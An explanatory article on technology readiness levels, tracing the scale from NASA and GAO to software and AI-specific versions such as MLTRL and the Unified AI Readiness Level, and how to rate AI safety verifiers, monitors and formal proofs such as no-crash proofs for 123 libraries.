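# Technology readiness levels for safety-relevant AI and verification software

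## What technology readiness levels are

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) are a scale from 1 to 9 that ranks a technology by the setting in which it has been shown to work. At level 1, researchers have reported little more than the basic principles. At level 9, the finished system has done its job in real use. Space agencies, defence departments and research funders use the scale to decide what to fund and what to build into a larger system. A readiness assessment is the documented review that assigns a level from evidence. Engineers designed the scale for spacecraft hardware and later applied it to software, then to AI and the tools that check AI, though it fits these later uses less well.

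### Origin and spread

According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived the first version of the scale in 1974. It had seven levels, which NASA formally defined in 1989, and the nine-level version followed in the 1990s. In the NASA white paper *Technology Readiness Levels*, Mankins (1995) presented the scale as a way to compare maturity consistently across different types of technology, but acknowledged that NASA had used it only on and off.

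An audit brought the scale from the space programme into weapons buying. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, asked the managers of 23 technologies, drawn from six commercial firms and five weapons programmes, what level each technology had reached when product development began. GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) reports that programmes that started with key technologies at levels 6 to 8 were meeting their targets, while defence programmes that had accepted level 5 or lower had large cost and schedule increases. GAO recommended that the Department of Defense adopt TRLs or something similar throughout, and require roughly level 7 before committing to develop and produce a weapon.

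The US Department of Defense endorsed TRLs in 2001, according to its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023). Its 2003 acquisition policy was less strict than GAO had wanted. According to GAO, the policy required technology to have worked in a relevant environment "or, preferably", an operational one. A relevant environment is the standard for levels 5 and 6. US law now prevents a major weapons programme from entering full development until an official certifies that its technology has worked "in a relevant environment", so a good deal of money depends on how that phrase is interpreted.

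The European Union adopted the scale for research funding and built it into its Horizon 2020 programme in 2014. Héder (2017), in *From NASA to EU*, traces the "various mutations" that turned a space engineering scale into an instrument of innovation policy, and the definitions became less concrete in the process. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published its own version, *Space systems*, in 2013, usually cited as ISO 16290. That standard, which ISO confirmed in 2024, applies primarily to space hardware, though its definitions "could be used in a wider domain in many cases".

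### The nine levels

Agencies word the levels slightly differently, so the table below gives the common meaning of each one beside a real case. The case is terrain relative navigation, in which a camera and software locate a lander by matching its view of the ground against images from orbit. Beauchamp and Frerking (2023), in *Technology Readiness Assessments using NASA's Best Practices Guide*, give the date of every step for this technology.

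| Level | What someone has shown | Terrain relative navigation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have reported the basic principles | 1989: study of precise landing on Mars |
| 2 | Developers have a concept or application, still speculative | 2004: concept and desired performance |
| 3 | Analysis and experiment support the critical function | 2005: matching of descent images to orbital images |
| 4 | Components work together in a laboratory | 2007: offline run on data from a rocket flight |
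| 5 | Components work in a relevant environment | 2013: real-time system on a prototype computer |
| 6 | A prototype system or subsystem works in a relevant environment | 2015: helicopter flights over varied ground |
| 7 | A prototype system works in an operational environment | 2015: pinpoint landings of a test rocket |
| 8 | The finished system passes its qualification tests | 2020: completed unit for the Mars 2020 mission |
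| 9 | The finished system has succeeded in real operations | 2021: landing on Mars |

NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* is a table that gives each level a definition and an exit criterion, which is always some kind of document. Level 1 requires a peer-reviewed publication, and level 9 requires documented results from a mission. Levels 4 to 7 require documented test performance that agrees with analytical predictions, so the developers must have predicted fairly accurately how well the technology would work, as well as shown that it works.

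The test environment changes from a laboratory environment at level 4 to a relevant environment at level 5. ISO defines a laboratory environment as a controlled setting for demonstrating principles and basic performance. It need not resemble the place of use. A relevant environment reproduces the features of real use that matter to the claim, but it can still be indoors. Terrain relative navigation, for example, reached level 5 in a laboratory. In 2007 its algorithms processed recorded data after the flight. By 2013 they ran in real time on prototype hardware, with a camera and a motion sensor that met the requirements for a Mars landing. An algorithm that computed correct positions too slowly for a landing could have passed the 2007 test but would have failed the later one.

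There is less agreement on how much of real use the test must reproduce. ISO asks for the "minimum subset" of the operational environment needed to demonstrate the critical functions. The US Department of Defense asks for stressing conditions that represent the full range of intended uses, and does not accept a few demonstrations under favourable conditions. Developers who cannot test the whole range may test the important uses and extend the results to the rest by accepted methods of analysis. A technology could plausibly meet ISO's requirement but not the department's. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) warns that terms such as "relevant environment" often mean different things to different organisations, so a bare "level 5" or "level 6" is hard to interpret until the rater names the definition and the test conditions.

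Level 7 introduces the operational environment, which is the setting of real use. The Department of Defense describes this as "a major step up from TRL 6", probably because the two kinds of test can reveal different problems. In a relevant environment, the testers choose the stresses, so they mostly find the kinds of failure they had already thought of. The department says operational testing is meant to expose design problems that nobody knew about.

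The navigation system went through this step in 2015. On the helicopter it computed positions while a crew flew the aircraft, but on the rocket it helped guide the vehicle to its landing point, so a wrong position could have made the rocket land in the wrong place. Beauchamp and Frerking define the operational environment as the place where the final product will operate, which for this product was Mars. Because the rocket flew on Earth, a strict reviewer might have withheld level 7. Most ratings above level 4 involve some judgement of this sort.

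### What a level does not measure

Bakke and Haskins (2018) call the scale ordinal, meaning that it ranks milestones without fixed distances between them. Terrain relative navigation, for example, took fifteen years to get from level 1 to level 2, about two years from level 3 to level 4, and about five from level 7 to level 8. ISO cautions that time and effort vary widely between technologies, and that a level does not indicate how much the next one will require.

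Arithmetic on levels is unreliable for the same reason. Conrow (2011), in *Estimating Technology Readiness Level Coefficients*, points out that operations such as averaging introduce errors. Suppose system A has parts at levels 3 and 9, while system B has parts at levels 5 and 6. A averages 6 and B averages 5.5, so A looks more mature. Replacing each level with the year in which terrain relative navigation reached it keeps these four levels in the same order, but A then averages 2013 (from 2005 and 2021) and B averages 2014 (from 2013 and 2015), so B looks more mature. The ranking changes because it depends on the spacing between levels, which the scale does not define.

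A TRL also doesn't measure quality. The Department of Defense notes that TRLs "are not a measure of design validity", so a mediocre design that has flown has a higher TRL than an excellent one that hasn't.

GAO explains that a readiness assessment does not "measure or assign a risk level to a project", or judge whether the project will meet its cost, schedule or performance goals. It can identify particular risks, such as a gap in the performance data, which a separate risk assessment must then quantify. People still use levels as risk scores. GAO reported in 1999 that the Air Force Research Laboratory treated level 6 as an acceptable risk for a weapon entering its definition stage. This use is partly reasonable, since an untried technology tends to have more unexpected problems. But risk also depends on how bad a failure would be, which levels do not measure, so a music recommender and a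 reactor shutdown system can both be at level 7.

Definitions of the middle levels refer to a "critical function". In the ISO standard, this means a function that needs verification because the technology, or its use, is new. The standard includes a warning not to confuse this with a "safety critical function". For example, if a delivery robot has a novel gripper and an emergency stop made from familiar parts, the gripper's function is critical in ISO's sense but the emergency stop's is not, even though a bystander's safety may depend on it.

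A level also applies to a particular use at a particular time. ISO allows reviewers to lower it when the same item goes into a different system, unless the new system is no more demanding than the old one. They may also lower it when components become obsolete or the people who knew how to build the item have left. Experts whom GAO consulted said a rating stays valid for one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes. In NASA's example, the space shuttle's fuel cells stay at level 9, while a proposal for a major improvement to them starts at level 1. The example does not settle how large a change must be to count as major, which is a problem for anyone rating software that changes every week.

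Organisations have responded to these gaps by adding more scales. The *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026) from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, lists technology readiness as one of five areas. The others cover manufacturing, buyers' commitment, whether a funded requirement exists, and whether troops are willing and able to adopt the result. The US Department of Defense also adopted a standard for human readiness levels in 2025. Its *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025) presents them as the department's first comparable system for evaluating a technology's readiness for humans.

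### Components, assurance tools and techniques

In AI safety, "the technology" can refer to any of three quite different things, so a rating means little unless the rater says which one.

An AI component with a safety function acts in the world to keep people from harm, as a pedestrian detector does when it triggers a car's brakes. The detector's operational environment is the road, including rain, low sun and people in unusual clothes. The generic levels apply to it much as they applied to the lander's navigation system.

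An assurance tool is software, such as a verifier, test harness or monitor, whose output serves as evidence that another system is safe or correct. For a verifier that analyses the pedestrian detector before release, the operational environment is the office where engineers decide whether to ship the detector, including their real models, computers and deadlines. The verifier could therefore reach level 9 without ever running in a car. A team that has run it only on small textbook networks has not shown that it works in operation, even if the detector is later installed in many cars.

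A safety technique not yet built into software is a method on paper, such as a mathematical argument that a certain way of training the detector limits how far a small change in the image can shift its answer. Even a correct argument may belong at level 1 or 2, because level 3 normally requires experiments as well as analysis, and running them requires at least some code.

Each of these objects has its own level, which does not transfer to the others. If a level 8 verifier approves a level 4 detector, the detector stays at level 4, though the evidence for it is now better. A new technique inside a long-established verifier also needs its own assessment. It is easy to confuse these levels in funding proposals, which often give a single number for the component, the tool that checked it and the theory behind both.

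### Missed violations and false alarms

A further difficulty is that assurance tools can run smoothly in their operational environment and still give wrong answers. For each case, a tool gives a verdict of safe, unsafe or undecided. A missed violation is a verdict of safe on an unsafe case, and a false alarm is a verdict of unsafe on a safe case.

Suppose the verifier checks, for each of 100 street scenes, whether a slight change in lighting could make the detector miss a pedestrian. The engineers already know that 90 scenes are safe and 10 are unsafe. In this invented example, the verifier gives the following verdicts.

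| True state of the scene | Verdict: safe | Verdict: unsafe | Verdict: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (90 scenes) | 80 | 4 | 6 |
| Unsafe (10 scenes) | 1 | 8 | 1 |

The verifier has raised four false alarms and missed one violation. Engineers will lose some time investigating the false alarms. Outside an exercise like this one, they would have little reason to investigate the missed violation, because people stop checking after a verdict of safe.

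The verifier is right on 88 scenes out of 100. Another tool with the same seven undecided verdicts, but five missed violations and no false alarms, would also be right on 88, and most people would much rather not rely on it. A sound verifier never misses a violation, but soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a useless program that always answered "undecided" would also be sound.

Beauchamp and Frerking stress that a readiness level is always relative to requirements, and they note that NASA's guide does not supply performance requirements. A limit on missed violations therefore counts towards a tool's level only if the people who commissioned the assessment wrote it into the requirements.

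## Software and AI versions of the scale

NASA and the US Department of Defense have each adapted the nine levels for software, and researchers have since written several versions for AI. The versions require different evidence, so a tool can be at level 7 on one and level 4 on another. Raters should pick a version before looking at any results, so that they aren't tempted to pick the one that gives the highest level.

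### Software definitions from NASA and the Department of Defense

NASA (2023) defines the levels in its systems engineering requirements. Each level has separate descriptions for hardware and software but one success criterion for both. The table shows the software descriptions and success criteria beside the evidence that the Department of Defense lists for software in the June 2023 edition of its guidebook.

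| Level | What the developers have done (NASA) | Success criterion (NASA) | Typical evidence (US defence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Described the basic architecture and mathematics | Peer-reviewed documentation of the research | Research articles, perhaps an early laboratory model |
| 2 | Coded the basic principles and experimented on synthetic data | Written description of the application, its feasibility and benefit | Analytic studies, small pieces of code, comparisons of competing technologies |
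| 3 | Tested critical properties with separate components | Results that validate predictions of key parameters | Algorithms running on a substitute processor in a laboratory |
| 4 | Joined the key components and defined the relevant environment | Test performance that agrees with predictions; definition of the relevant environment | Stand-alone prototype working on a synthetic full-scale problem or on fully representative data |
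| 5 | Tested the end-to-end software in a relevant environment | Test performance that agrees with predictions; scaling requirements; predictions for later phases | Architecture diagram with critical performance requirements; software under configuration management |
| 6 | Run a prototype on full-scale, realistic problems | Test performance that agrees with predictions | Measurements of throughput, scalability and reliability; analysis of how the test setting differs from real use |
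| 7 | Integrated a prototype with operational systems and removed most bugs | Test performance that agrees with predictions | Measurements of critical properties, including cybersecurity, against requirements in the operational environment |
| 8 | Finished debugging, documentation, verification and validation | Test performance that verifies predictions | Severity 1 and 2 defects resolved or confirmed; few of severity 3 still open |
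| 9 | Operated the system successfully, with support in place | Results from the mission | Reports on the production version; a working process for fixing defects |

By NASA's descriptions, the verifier from the previous section, which checks a pedestrian detector before release, would be at level 2 once its developers had coded the basic method and tried it on made-up networks. At level 4, its main parts would run together, and the developers would have documented what counts as a relevant environment for the tool. At level 5, the whole program would read detectors in the car company's format. Level 6 requires a detector of realistic size, and level 7 requires a prototype that works inside the company's real release process. For level 9, engineers must have used the finished tool successfully on real release decisions.

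NASA's success criteria are weaker than these descriptions. From level 4 to level 8, the main criterion is that test results match predictions, and at levels 6 and 7 it is the only one. If the developers predict that the verifier will miss one violation in ten and a test confirms this, they have met the criterion with a tool that nobody should rely on. The criterion also doesn't specify a minimum number of test cases, who chooses them, or who runs the test. A lenient reviewer could let such a verifier through until level 8. A reviewer could stop it there because NASA's description of that level includes completed verification, which NASA defines as proof that a product complies with its requirements.

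Good predictions are also hard to make for some software. One of NASA's examples for level 5 is a six-metre space telescope, whose developers tested one-metre mirrors at 30 kelvin and extrapolated the results to full size. Physical theory supports that extrapolation, but engineers have nothing as dependable for predicting a neural network's error rate on new images. If a team uses its last test score as the prediction for its next test, it is mostly checking that the two sets of images are alike.

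Another NASA table, from its Earth Science Technology Office, is inconsistent at level 6. The title describes a demonstration "in an operational environment", but the hardware description has the prototype running in a relevant environment, and the software description names no environment. A team that has tested its verifier on full-size detectors, but only in its own laboratory, could claim level 6 under the software description but not under the title. NASA's systems engineering requirements, which take precedence when NASA directives conflict, use "relevant environment" at level 6. Someone who has seen only the Earth science table can't know this, so a rater who reports a "NASA level 6" should name the document.

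NASA's *Technology Readiness Assessment Best Practices Guide* (Frerking, Kline and colleagues, 2020) does not settle these points for software. It "does not address the maturity of software itself", refers readers to NASA's software engineering requirements, and has no software column in its table of levels. For ground equipment, the guide suggests running the new technology in "shadow mode" beside current operations, an approach that also applies to assurance tools. A car company could run the verifier on every release for some months while its engineers kept deciding by their old method, and then compare the two sets of decisions.

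The Department of Defense gives raters more to check than NASA does. At level 7, it compares measurements with requirements, while NASA compares them with predictions. If the requirement allows one missed violation in a thousand, a verifier that misses one in ten fails, even if its developers predicted that rate. From level 5 up, developers must supply a detailed architecture that shows every component affecting the critical software. From level 7 up, they need evidence of acceptable performance under realistic load, user interaction, security threats and communication delays. For the verifier, these conditions could include thirty engineers submitting detectors on the day before a release, or a supplier submitting a detector built to fool it.

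These definitions still have gaps for assurance tools. The evidence for level 8 depends on how severe each remaining defect is, but the table does not define which defects are severe, so the rater has to decide in advance to put missed violations in the most severe class. The department also warns that a readiness assessment may not address reliability or system safety. Anyone rating a tool for a defence programme should check the wording of the February 2025 edition of the guidebook, which MITRE links to. MITRE also lists a separate Software Readiness Level as "coming soon".

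### Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels

Neither set of software definitions covers a model's training data or how retraining the model should affect its readiness level. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) proposed a scale that covers both. The scale, called Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels (MLTRL), runs from 0 to 9, with a review at every level. Lavin and colleagues considered NASA's full process excessive for most machine learning, but thought that ordinary software teams moved too quickly from a trained model to a released product.

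At level 0, researchers work out an idea and its mathematics, often without any data, and only the head of the laboratory reviews it. At level 1, they run small experiments on sample or synthetic data, and colleagues review the science. Lavin and colleagues discourage full test coverage at this stage because the code is supposed to be quick and rough. At level 2, the team moves the work to testbeds that closely match real conditions. It also writes a formal requirements document, with a method for checking each requirement, and reviewers expect reproducible analyses.

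Engineers join the review at level 3, where the code must reach prototype quality. At level 4 the team needs real data from the intended use and must show that the model is useful in at least one practical application, with several datasets for each application. At level 5 the researchers hand the technology over to a product team, after completing every check they set at level 2. Lavin and colleagues want this review to be difficult because passing it commits money and staff. They report that companies often skip this stage.

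At level 6, the team brings the code up to product quality and tests the model on data from new sources and on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make it fail. The reviewers check compliance with the law. At level 7, the team integrates the model into existing systems and compares successive versions of it on a fixed "golden dataset". The team also runs metamorphic tests, which check that related inputs give suitably related outputs. For example, a detector that finds a pedestrian in a photograph should normally find the same pedestrian when the photograph is mirrored.

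At level 8, the team tests the finished system in ways that limit the damage from a failure, such as shadow testing or releasing it to a few users first. A panel representing all stakeholders then reviews every requirement. Level 9 is deployment, and the reviews continue at regular intervals. The team must monitor for drift, which occurs when the incoming data, or the relation between the data and the right answer, no longer matches what the model learned.

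MLTRL also includes planned returns to lower levels, which Lavin and colleagues call switchbacks. After level 2, for example, part of a project may become a product while another part returns to basic research. A stricter rule applies at level 9, where any change to a component of the deployed system, however small, sends it back to level 7 or earlier. A team that updates its model every week may therefore hardly ever be at level 9.

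Each technology carries a TRL Card, a short record of its level, owners, reviewers, data, results and known limits. Lavin and colleagues include a card for a level 4 model that helps experts inspect brain tissue. The card lists a classification accuracy above 0.97 on the five main types of brain cancer, and the assumption that training and production images come from exactly the same sensors. Its warning that a change of imaging source requires retraining the full model would be more useful to a hospital with a different scanner than the accuracy figure or the level.

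MLTRL applies the minimum rule, so a system with several parts takes the level of its lowest-rated part. The evidence for MLTRL as a whole consists of case histories, including one of Lavin's own projects. They show that teams can follow the process, but not how the same projects would have gone without it.

### The AI Watch scale

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues took a simpler approach for AI Watch, a European Commission initiative. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, describe the AI Watch scale as the usual nine levels interpreted for AI. Levels 1 to 4 correspond to laboratory conditions, levels 5 and 6 to relevant or simulated ones, and levels 7 to 9 to real operation. In regulated fields, a system needs certification from the competent authority to reach level 8.

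The main addition is a chart that plots readiness against generality, meaning how broad a capability the technology is supposed to have. On such a chart, the verifier might be at level 8 for changes of lighting in one family of pedestrian detectors, level 5 for any image classifier and level 2 for neural networks in general. Describing the verifier simply as "at level 8" would be badly misleading for the two broader uses.

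Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found that only narrow applications reached the highest levels. That finding is now dated, because general-purpose language models have since come into everyday use. But the chart is still useful for these models, because one that millions of people use as a writing assistant may be no more than a laboratory experiment as a monitor of other AI systems. According to Vasquez and colleagues, the scale's weakness is that it has no AI-specific conditions for moving up a level. Raters must state the scope of a claim, but the scale gives them little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough.

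### The AI Readiness Framework

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) proposes an AI Readiness Framework with five criteria for AI in military systems. A system has to meet a minimum standard on every criterion as it moves towards deployment.

Alignment means that the system's behaviour stays within the goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement that commanders have set. Evaluators can test alignment by red-teaming, which means trying to provoke forbidden behaviour. Justified confidence means having enough test evidence to trust the system in its intended role. Browne and Bailey ask whether a 5% error rate is tolerable, and the answer may differ between a system that makes recommendations and one that controls a weapon.

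Governance covers accountability, version control, monitoring after release and a way to shut the system down. Data readiness concerns how well the training and test data match the conditions of use, so a drone's vision model trained only on summer images would score low for winter use. Human readiness concerns the operators, who need to know when the system is likely to be wrong. The evidence might be the share of operators qualified on the system, or their performance in exercises. Evaluators could perhaps use the Department of Defense's human readiness standard for this criterion.

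Browne and Bailey want an independent team to carry out the assessment, because developers tend to be optimistic. They concede that alignment is partly a value judgement and that governance can become a formality. They set few thresholds, so two careful evaluators could follow the framework and reach different answers. For alignment, for example, they suggest that a system might pass if extensive testing shows no violation of certain constraints, but they do not say how extensive the testing must be.

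The framework builds on a 2024 preprint by Browne, Pike and Bailey, an interview study that calls it the AI Readiness Level. According to Vasquez and colleagues, the defence experts interviewed considered TRLs an ineffective metric for AI. In the case studies, some commercially mature products (TRL 9) scored as low as 1 on the new scale.

This gap follows partly from how the scale works. The criteria are minimum thresholds, so one serious failure can keep a product near the bottom however long people have used it. A commercial product may also never have had to satisfy a military standard. The interviews are good evidence that practitioners are dissatisfied with TRLs, but to show that the new scores are more useful, someone would have to check whether low-scoring products later fail more often.

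### The Unified AI Readiness Level

Vasquez and colleagues built the Unified AI Readiness Level from the AI Watch scale, MLTRL and a third model that rates several aspects of data and algorithms separately. Its levels depend mainly on the most advanced setting in which the technology has been shown to work. It shares an abbreviation with the scale from the interview study, so writing out both names avoids confusion.

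| Unified level | Evidence required | TRL | MLTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Principles, with no experiment yet | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Exploratory experiments on sample or synthetic data | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Proof of principle on testbeds or benchmarks, with defined metrics | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | Parts joined up and working together under controlled conditions | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | Successful tests in a relevant environment, using real data typical of the intended use | 5 | 4 |
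| 6 | A capability that works within a larger workflow, ready to hand to a product team | 6 | 5 |
| 7 | A prototype running in the operational environment, for example as a pilot | 7 | 6–7 |
| 8 | A complete system that has passed verification and any necessary certification | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | Sustained operation with monitoring and maintenance | 9 | 9 |

The right-hand columns show how easy it is to misread an MLTRL number. MLTRL level 4 already requires real data from the intended use, so it corresponds to about level 5 on the ordinary scale. At the top of the scale, Vasquez and colleagues require more than NASA does after launch. A product without any monitoring stays at level 8, even if it has many users.

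Known problems can then lower the level. Vasquez and colleagues consider six areas: use case definition, data access, data quality, the legality of using the data, expert knowledge, and the choice and tuning of the algorithm. A serious gap in one of them limits the whole rating to 6 or 4, depending on how bad it is. For example, a successful pilot of an AI monitor is evidence for level 7, but the monitor is rated 4 if the company cannot show that it had the right to use the training data.

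Vasquez and colleagues wanted a scale that a person or a language model could apply from a written description alone, and their RAIL classifier automates this. The rater therefore treats any of the six areas that the description omits as neutral. This is convenient for classification but risky for safety, because a team that admits to poor data gets a lower level than one that does not mention it. Anyone who can question the developers should ask about all six areas and not rely on the description.

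### Comparing the versions

| Scale | What it measures | Evidence it names | Who can apply it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA software levels | The setting in which software has worked | Test results that agree with predictions | Reviewers with the test reports | Acceptable error rates, training data |
| US defence software levels | The setting, and performance against requirements | Architecture, measurements under load, security tests, defect records | Assessors with access to the developers' records | Training data, retraining, the cost of wrong verdicts |
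| MLTRL | Maturity of a model, its data and its code | Requirements, TRL Cards, test suites, monitoring logs | The team, with more kinds of reviewer at later levels | Common pass marks, since each team writes its own requirements |
| AI Watch scale | Readiness at a stated generality | Test setting; certification in regulated fields | Experts who can judge the scope of the claim | AI-specific conditions for moving up |
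| AI Readiness Framework | Readiness of a military AI system and its users | Scenario tests, data statistics, audits, training records | An independent evaluation team | Most numerical thresholds |
| Unified AI Readiness Level | The most advanced setting shown, limited by known gaps | Statements in a written description | Anyone with the description, or a language model | Problems that the description omits |

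### Whether AI needs its own scale

The best reason to keep plain TRLs is that people already know them. GAO's *Appendix VIII* notes that government agencies and other organisations commonly use the nine levels, so a funder can rate a new battery and a new verifier on the same scale. Plain TRLs are also fairly simple, because they are based on where a technology has worked. AI scales, by contrast, keep multiplying. Besides the ones above, Vasquez and colleagues mention an eleven-level scale built around use cases and a nine-level one for clinical AI. An outsider learns very little from "level 6" on one of these. Plain TRLs are only partly better in this respect, since GAO adds that some organisations tailor their definitions too.

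Browne and Bailey argue for a separate scale because an AI system can reach TRL 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data, and because TRLs do not explicitly account for data quality, transparency or human trust. On unfamiliar inputs, a defender of plain TRLs could fairly blame the people who chose the tests rather than the scale. Under the Department of Defense's definition of a relevant environment, a pedestrian detector meant for all seasons but tested only on summer streets should never have reached level 5.

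But this reply works better for hardware than for AI. Engineers can test a metal bracket under a few loads and calculate how it will behave under others. For a neural network, there is often no accepted method for using results on tested images to predict performance on untested ones. The plain definition sets the right requirement, but it gives someone rating an AI system no practical way to tell when the tests have covered enough. It also has no rule for a model that changes after release.

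A low score on the broader AI scales is ambiguous when one number covers technical maturity, governance and training. It could mean an untested idea or a widely used product with poor oversight, and these need different remedies. It seems better to keep reporting the plain TRL to outsiders and to use the AI-specific criteria as extra requirements that a tool must meet before it moves up a level. That keeps the levels roughly comparable and lets readers see which requirement a tool has not yet met.

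### Which version suits which tool

For a conventional verifier, the US defence software levels are the best starting point. The verifier has no training data of its own, so much of MLTRL would not apply. The defence levels cover the three important questions: whether the verifier can handle models of realistic size, whether it works on the engineers' real computers under normal load, and whether its developers have fixed the serious defects. The levels set no limit on missed violations, so the rater has to add one.

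A learned monitor is a trained model that watches another system and raises an alarm. MLTRL suits it better because the monitor depends on its training data and can get worse without a change to its code. Updating the watched system also changes the monitor's inputs. Raters should therefore count the watched system as a component, so that an update returns the monitor to level 7 for new tests. They should also use the human readiness criterion from Browne and Bailey, since an alarm achieves little if staff have learned to ignore it.

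For a research prototype that involves machine learning, the Unified AI Readiness Level is the most practical scale, because an outsider can apply it to a published paper. MLTRL would require internal review records, which Vasquez and colleagues point out are rarely visible from outside. For a prototype that is ordinary code, such as a first implementation of a new proof method, NASA's levels 1 to 4 are enough. Most such prototypes will be at level 3 or 4, and it is useful to establish whether their parts have ever run together.

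## Defining the tool, the claim and the cost of a wrong verdict

After choosing a scale, and still before looking at any results, raters should write down exactly what they are rating. This description, called the claim scope, lists the versions, inputs, properties, platforms and uses for which they assert a level.

### Claim scope

To rate a verifier that checks a pedestrian detector before release, raters have to specify its version, the property it checks, its users and the decision that depends on its verdict. The version includes everything that can change a verdict, such as the solver and the time limit per scene, because a longer limit can turn "undecided" into an answer. The property needs a number because "small changes in lighting" is too vague. The users matter because an experienced engineer knows that "undecided" often means the program ran out of time, while a newcomer may take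 it for a pass.

The table gives two claims about the same invented program.

| | Narrow claim | Broad claim |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.2, default solver, ten minutes per scene | Any 3.x release, any settings |
| Inputs | The company's own detectors | Any image-recognition network |
| Property | Brightness changes up to 10% do not hide a pedestrian | No change of weather hides a pedestrian |
| Platform | The company's Linux servers | Any workstation |
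| Users | Five trained engineers | Engineers at any supplier |
| Decision | Whether a detector goes on to track tests | Whether a car goes on sale |
| Evidence | A year of real decisions, with support in place | Laboratory runs on full-scale synthetic rain scenes |
| Level | 9 | 4 |

Both ratings are correct. Vasquez and colleagues have a rule that, in such cases, the rater assigns the level that the evidence supports at the breadth the developers claim. If the developers restrict their claim, the tool is rated within that restriction and usually gets a higher level.

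Narrowing a claim is legitimate, but a claim that covers only the scenes already tested would be of no use to anyone with a new scene, however well supported it was. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a rating should therefore check that their own case falls inside each row. A supplier who runs version 3.2 on its own detector is outside the narrow claim in at least two rows, so the level 9 rating does not apply.

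### A bounded claim: the proofs for 123 libraries

A real example is the set of proofs in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a joint project with the company Theorem. The project started from fuzzing, in which a small program called a harness feeds a software library huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can test only some of the possible inputs, and Anthropic and Theorem wanted a proof that covered all of them up to a size limit.

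*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that compiles a library and its existing harness into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor. The pipeline then combines that program with a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux, and generates the statement that the program never crashes. Anthropic's model Claude writes a proof, and the core of the Rocq proof checker accepts or rejects it. When Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the pipeline generates a new statement about the patched program.

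The result covers 239 entry points (harnesses) across 123 libraries. For every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, with no memory-safety error and no failed assertion (a check written into the code). This holds for every response from Linux and every memory layout the model allows. The programs are single-threaded and statically linked (they contain all the library code they need). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the model assumes a fixed memory budget. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs don't cover multithreading, dynamic linking or abnormal hardware behaviour.

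This is a strong result. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes, while experts needed about twenty person-years to verify one small operating system kernel, seL4. It also uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. But saying that "123 libraries are now proved safe" would overstate the result, for reasons shown in most rows of the scope table.

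The version matters because some proofs are about patched code. Someone who installed the library before the patch has a different program, which may still contain the bug. The property matters because a program can run without crashing and still give a wrong answer. Some harnesses test for more than crashes, for example by compressing data, decompressing it and checking that the result matches the original, and their proofs cover that check too.

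The platform matters because the proofs concern machine code. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, points out that x86 processors are harder to model than RISC-V processors but much more widely used. A mistake in a library's source code would often show up on both, so the RISC-V proof is some evidence that the x86 version is correct, but it doesn't prove it, since the compiler produces different instructions for each platform.

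The least obvious limit is the way the harness calls the library. Lim and colleagues illustrate it with a small library of their own that reads data in pieces. The harness opens a 64-byte stream, reads once and closes it, which is safe. A normal user might read 40 bytes and then ask for 40 more. Only 24 bytes remain, but the library compares the request with the total of 64 and allows it, so the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. The no-crash proof for this harness would be correct even though the library has a serious bug.

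Lim and colleagues want to replace such harnesses with ones that try every legal sequence of calls, and have released examples for 29 libraries. Although they are promoting their own approach and concede that the new harnesses are harder to prove, their objection holds because it follows directly from what the theorem states. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make the same point about AI-written proofs generally, arguing that the hard part is now choosing the specification and the model.

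The pipeline itself has handled real libraries at full size, which fits NASA's description of level 6 for software. Level 7 would require a prototype working within the process maintainers use to release a library. A rater could reasonably give the pipeline level 6 for programs of this kind and a much lower level for multithreaded ones.

### Critical parts and the minimum rule

After fixing the scope, raters list the parts that the claim depends on. GAO defines a critical technology as one that is novel and that the system needs to meet its performance requirements. ISO similarly defines a critical function by its novelty. GAO suggests starting from a work breakdown structure, a tree that divides the end product into smaller and smaller elements, and going through every element.

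GAO sets no limit on the number of critical technologies. Listing too many sends attention and money to parts that don't need them, but an assessment that lists too few can miss the part that will fail. In 2015 the US Navy assessed its $126 billion plan for twelve Columbia-class submarines and did not identify several technologies as critical. GAO concluded that the Navy had understated the technical risk, and that Congress may not have had full information when it committed money.

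GAO's test of novelty is too narrow for assurance tools, because an old and familiar part can also produce a wrong verdict. Raters should also ask whether a fault in the part could turn an unsafe case into a verdict of safe. In the pedestrian verifier, the part that converts the detector into the verifier's format may be routine code that nobody has changed for years. If it drops a layer of the network, the verifier's analysis will be correct but will apply to a different detector from the one being assessed.

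Two cases suggest that this is a practical concern. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) describes how a bug in an internal dependency made Cryspen's formally verified cryptographic library produce incorrect outputs. Symbolic Software is a harsh critic of Cryspen, but its point holds regardless, because users got wrong results whichever layer the bug was in. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer fuzzed a verified compression program and found a buffer overflow in the runtime, the underlying support software, which the proof did not cover.

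These failures explain the minimum rule, which sets a system's level at the lowest level among its essential parts. Every verdict depends on all of these parts, so a strong one can't make up for a weak one, and averaging their levels would hide the weakness. If the converter corrupts one detector in twenty, for example, the verifier will analyse the wrong network in at least one case in twenty, even if its solver is flawless.

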